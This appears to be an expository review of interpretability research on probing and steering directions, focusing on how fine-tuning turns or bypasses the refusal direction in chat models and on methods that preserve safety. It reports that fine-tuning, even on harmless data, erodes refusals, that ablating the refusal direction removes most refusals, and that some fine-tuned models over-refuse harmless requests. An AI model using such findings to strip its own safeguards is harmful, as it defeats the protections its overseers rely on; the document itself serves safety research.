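A probe only has to correlate with a concept, but a steering direction has to change what the model does, so later layers must respond to it. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests kept working in successor models, but this does not show that the probes' directions could steer those models. Dalton's probes for addition could identify a carry but not change it.

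### Reading a concept and changing it

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses along a continuous family of directions:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the average activity with the concept minus the average without it, Σ describes how activity varies among examples of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w puts little weight on directions in which examples of the same class vary widely, which makes it a good probe. When λ is very large, w points along Δμ.

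Suppose the class averages of two units differ by Δμ = (3, 1), and the units vary independently within each class, with variances of 9 and 1. With λ = 0, w points along (1, 3), because the first unit is noisier. This direction is a better probe than (3, 1), with an AUC of 0.84 compared with 0.78. But a push along (1, 3) moves the activity only 60% as far along the line between the two averages as an equal push along (3, 1), so it steers less effectively if behaviour depends on movement along that line.

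Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Stronger steering changes behaviour more but also disturbs the model more, so they compared directions at equal side effects, measured by how much the model's predictions changed on neutral sentences. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering. Probes worked best when λ was one to three times the average variance within a class, with AUCs of 0.96–0.98. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction closer to Δμ. As a probe, Δμ had an AUC of only 0.60–0.89. When they varied the layer, the same pattern appeared in 59 of 60 combinations.

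The difference mattered most for truthfulness, where the best probe had only 21–64% of Δμ's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ. An intermediate direction steered 27–56% better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

The experiment used linear maps to move directions between the three unrelated models, but it did not include successors. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of their AUC above chance, while Δμ kept 44–93% of its steering effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. Measured by d′, which has no ceiling, the probes kept 65–79% and still did better than Δμ in 9 of the 12 cases.

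### Three changes with similar effects

Fine-tuning can rotate a direction, shift activity along an unchanged direction, or alter how later layers respond to it. If the later layers are roughly linear, adding the direction v to the activity with strength α changes the output by about αg·v, where g is a vector of how strongly the output depends on each unit.

In the following example, a model refuses a request when g·x is above 3. The original steering direction is (1, 0).

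| | Harmful request | Harmless request | Difference | g | Score of harmful request | Effect of adding (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 4 | +1 |
| Direction turns | (1, 4) | (1, 1) | (0, 3) | (1, 0) | 1 | +1 |
| Activity shifts | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | +1 |
| Later layers change | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

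Either turning the direction or changing the later layers stops the model from refusing. If only the direction turns, the cosine between the old and new directions falls, but the old direction would still steer the model, while a newly fitted one, (0, 1), would have no effect. If only the later layers change, the old direction stops steering, but the cosine does not fall.

Each change therefore needs its own measurement. To detect a turn, researchers fit the direction again and calculate the cosine similarity between the new and old directions. To detect a shift, they run the same text through both versions of the model and project the difference in activity onto the old direction. To test the later layers, they add the same direction to both versions and compare the effects on the output.

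Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor shifts in a model's character. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector is the difference between a model's average activity when it shows a trait and when it does not. Fine-tuning can shift activity along such a vector and bring out an unwanted trait. Researchers can subtract the vector afterwards to suppress the trait, or add it during fine-tuning to prevent the shift. With the vector added, the training data put less pressure on the weights to produce the shift, and the researchers remove the vector once training ends.

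*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) measures a shift of this kind. Researchers steered a teacher model along a chosen vector, then trained student models on number sequences the teacher produced. With LoRA, the similarity between the change in the students' activity and the teacher's vector exceeded 0.5 for every trait tested within 1,000 training steps. With full fine-tuning, it exceeded 0.3. Random vectors also had a detectable effect on the students, so the vector does not need to represent a meaningful concept.

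If training works mainly by shifting activity along an existing direction, steering the original model along that direction should have a similar effect. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested this on 137 questions in which a model should follow the text it has been given. The original model did so 46.7% of the time, and training on preferred and rejected answers raised this to 75.9%. Steering the original model raised it to 58.4%, which is 40% of the gain from training. An existing direction can therefore account for part of the gain, but most of it must have come from something else.

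*Steering Awareness* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can change how later layers respond to an added direction. Researchers trained a model to report when they had added a direction to its activity. They fitted maps for the original and fine-tuned models to predict how an added direction changes activity in later layers. The maps were about equally accurate, with cosines of 0.79 and 0.83 between predicted and actual changes, but the changes they predicted pointed in different directions. The fine-tuned model reported an injection when researchers injected the change predicted for it, but not when they injected the change predicted for the original model.

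Later layers do not always change this much. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) used a direction that makes Qwen3-8B behave more as it does when it reasons at length. After reinforcement learning, the same intervention at the same layer still raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.3%, close to what the original model achieved in its reasoning mode. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve performance on maths problems. Vectors from chat and maths versions of a model gave the base model 28–74% of the gain it got from its own vectors. These results do not show whether the loss came from a turned direction or from altered later layers.

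### What happens to the refusal direction

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) describes the finding that made refusal a standard test case. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controlled refusal in 13 models. This direction is the difference between a model's average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Later studies have found several refusal directions in some models, so the measurements below may miss part of the change.

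Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their chat versions. The direction separating true from false statements stayed very similar, and either version's direction could steer the other. The refusal direction differed between versions. The chat model's direction could steer the base model, but the base model's had only a limited effect in the chat model. This may be because a base model has barely learned to refuse, so its direction may represent the topic of a request more than the decision to refuse it.

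The direction after fine-tuning also depends on the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, taught three base models to refuse by imitation, by imitation with written reasoning, or by training on preferred and rejected answers. Each method produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In the late layers of Gemma-2-9B, the imitation and preference directions were still fairly similar, with a cosine of 0.72–0.80, but the imitation model complied with 44.2% of disguised harmful requests and the preference model with only 3.4%. The preference method also used a somewhat different set of prompts, which may explain part of that gap.

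In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B during ten passes over harmless training data, made up of reasoning problems and general dialogue. They measured the cosine between the current and starting directions in every layer at several checkpoints. The direction drifted throughout training in all three models, most sharply during the first pass. The drift grew with depth in the Llama models and was greatest in the middle layers in Qwen. Over the same period, the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from 6–19% to 61–71%.

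The direction turned as the model became less safe, but this does not mean that one change caused the other. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found only a weak relationship between cosine and overall performance in publicly available fine-tuned models. Cosines with the original chat model ranged from 0.18 (a turn of about 80°) to 1.00 in the Llama-3.2-1B family and from 0.71 to 0.98 in the Qwen3-1.7B family. The Llama group also included the base model from before chat training and a model whose makers had deliberately weakened its refusals, so its range does not reflect ordinary fine-tuning alone.

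The overall performance score averages safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability, so the weak relationship does not rule out a stronger link with safety alone. For example, two Qwen models kept a direction close to the original, but their average scores were 13.8 and 10.1 points lower than the original model's. The first lost 13.5 points on safety. The second lost none, and most of its decline came from refusing harmless requests and from lower general ability.

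### When geometry and behaviour come apart

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment is the strongest evidence that preserving a direction is not the same as preserving safe behaviour. They fine-tuned two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on code, German summaries and science questions, one task after another in three orders. Some runs also replayed 500 stored requests, 350 harmful and 150 harmless, to protect safety.

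One replay method trained the model to imitate supplied responses, which refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones. The other, a form of distillation, trained it to match the original model's scores for each possible next token. The team tested each method alone, both together, and neither.

| Model | Replay | Cosine with original direction | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
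|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original model | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| | None | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| | Supplied responses | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| | Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| | Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original model | 1.000 | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| | None | 0.891 | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| | Supplied responses | 0.827 | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| | Distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 74.9% |
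| | Both | 0.992 | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The harmless requests in the last column came from a benchmark of prompts that sound dangerous, so even the original Llama model refused most of them.

In Mistral, the direction turned by about 43° without replay and 44° with supplied responses, but the model trained without replay answered about 70% of harmful requests, while the one trained with supplied responses answered 1%. Distillation barely changed the direction, but in Mistral it also preserved the original model's tendency to answer harmful requests. A cosine near 1 indicates that this tendency has changed little, which is reassuring only if the original model was safe.

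The team also tested whether refusals still depended on the direction by removing each model's current direction from its activity. In Llama, this eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after training on supplied responses. That last model still refused nearly all harmful requests, so it must have relied mostly on something else, such as other directions. A researcher who tracked only the cosine would have missed that the direction had largely stopped mattering for refusal.

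In other models, the old direction remains useful after the model has become less safe. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, examined a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on medical text. They measured how much one layer added to the activity along the refusal direction r when the model read harmful requests. With W₁ and x₁ for the layer's weights and input in the original model, and W₂ and x₂ in the fine-tuned one, the loss has two parts:

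r·W₁x₁ − r·W₂x₂ = r·(W₁ − W₂)x₂ + r·W₁(x₁ − x₂)

The layer's contribution along r fell by about a quarter. Changes to the layer's own weights caused almost none of this drop, so earlier layers must have been supplying a weaker signal.

Strengthening the original direction in the fine-tuned model reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%. Strengthening a direction fitted to the fine-tuned model reduced it only to 25%. A newer direction does not necessarily steer better, as in the example where the direction turns but the later layers do not. According to Chhabra and colleagues, the original direction worked better because it responded much more selectively to harmful requests at the position just before the response begins.

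They then developed a more targeted version of this repair and tested it on five fine-tuned models. In each model's domain, such as medicine or finance, the share of harmful requests answered fell by 1.4 to 65 percentage points. Refusals of harmless requests changed by −0.8 to +1.3 points. They adjusted the strength of the repair separately for each model, so a single setting might work less well.

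Han and Takahashi transferred a direction from the original chat model to many successors, using fixed settings within each family. In the Llama-3.2-1B family, where fine-tuning had lowered the safety score by an average of 4.9 points, the transferred direction raised it by about 8.5 points. Safety also improved in the Qwen family, but refusals of harmless requests rose more, or general ability fell more, than in the Llama family.

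These successes are consistent with the poor transfer found by Du, Li and colleagues, who started from a base model. Chhabra's team and Han and Takahashi took their directions from chat models that had already been trained to refuse.

### Can training hold the direction still?

Du, Fan and colleagues tried to prevent drift with a method called ProCon. They added a penalty to the training objective:

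total loss = task loss + α × Σ|r·x_now − r·x_start|

The sum runs over all layers and the tokens of the target response. For each token, the penalty compares the activity's projection onto the original refusal direction with its value before training. This directly limits shifts along the direction, but not turning of the direction itself. In practice the penalty reduced both, since the cosine also stayed closer to 1.

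A weak penalty throughout training helped, but Llama-3 still answered 62.7% of harmful requests, down from 71.3%. Stronger penalties protected safety better but reduced the gains on the task. Because most of the drift occurred early, the team then applied a strong penalty only at the start of training. A further version added 1,000 examples about safety.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Standard training | Early penalty | Early penalty and safety examples |
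|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful requests answered | 6.1% | 61.2% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| | Reasoning accuracy | 41.6% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful requests answered | 5.7% | 71.3% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| | Reasoning accuracy | 73.6% | 76.6% | 77.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | Harmful requests answered | 18.9% | 69.1% | 33.5% | 17.6% |
| | Reasoning accuracy | 63.4% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 76.0% |

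All three models maintained their task performance. The penalty alone only partly preserved safety, but adding the safety examples brought it close to its starting level in Llama-3 and Qwen2. The examples were not enough on their own, since Llama-2 still answered 35.3% of harmful requests when they were used without the penalty.

Du, Fan and colleagues conclude that drift of the refusal direction is a key cause of the loss of safety. Their results are consistent with this, but the penalty restricts activity in every layer and may also protect safety in other ways. Their safety scores count only harmful responses, so they would not show whether a model had started refusing harmless requests, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's safest models did.

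Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, held several refusal directions in place at once. They first ran a stress test without this protection, using ten harmful training examples. Activity on harmful requests moved away from the original directions, and when the team refitted the directions, they had turned too. Both changes accompanied the loss of refusals, so the test does not show which mattered more.

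RefusalGuard leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns small edits to its activity, with a penalty on any edit that falls along the original refusal directions. After the same stress test, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B answered at most 3% of harmful requests, compared with 68–75% after LoRA. But accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks was 6 to 10 percentage points lower than with LoRA. On one of them, the maths benchmark GSM8K, Gemma scored 60.4% instead of 70.5%. Because LoRA changes the weights and RefusalGuard does not, the penalty may not account for all of the difference in safety or accuracy.

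Distillation also kept the direction nearly unchanged in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, with little loss of performance on the new tasks. Mistral's average code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with all four training methods, up from 9.8 before training.
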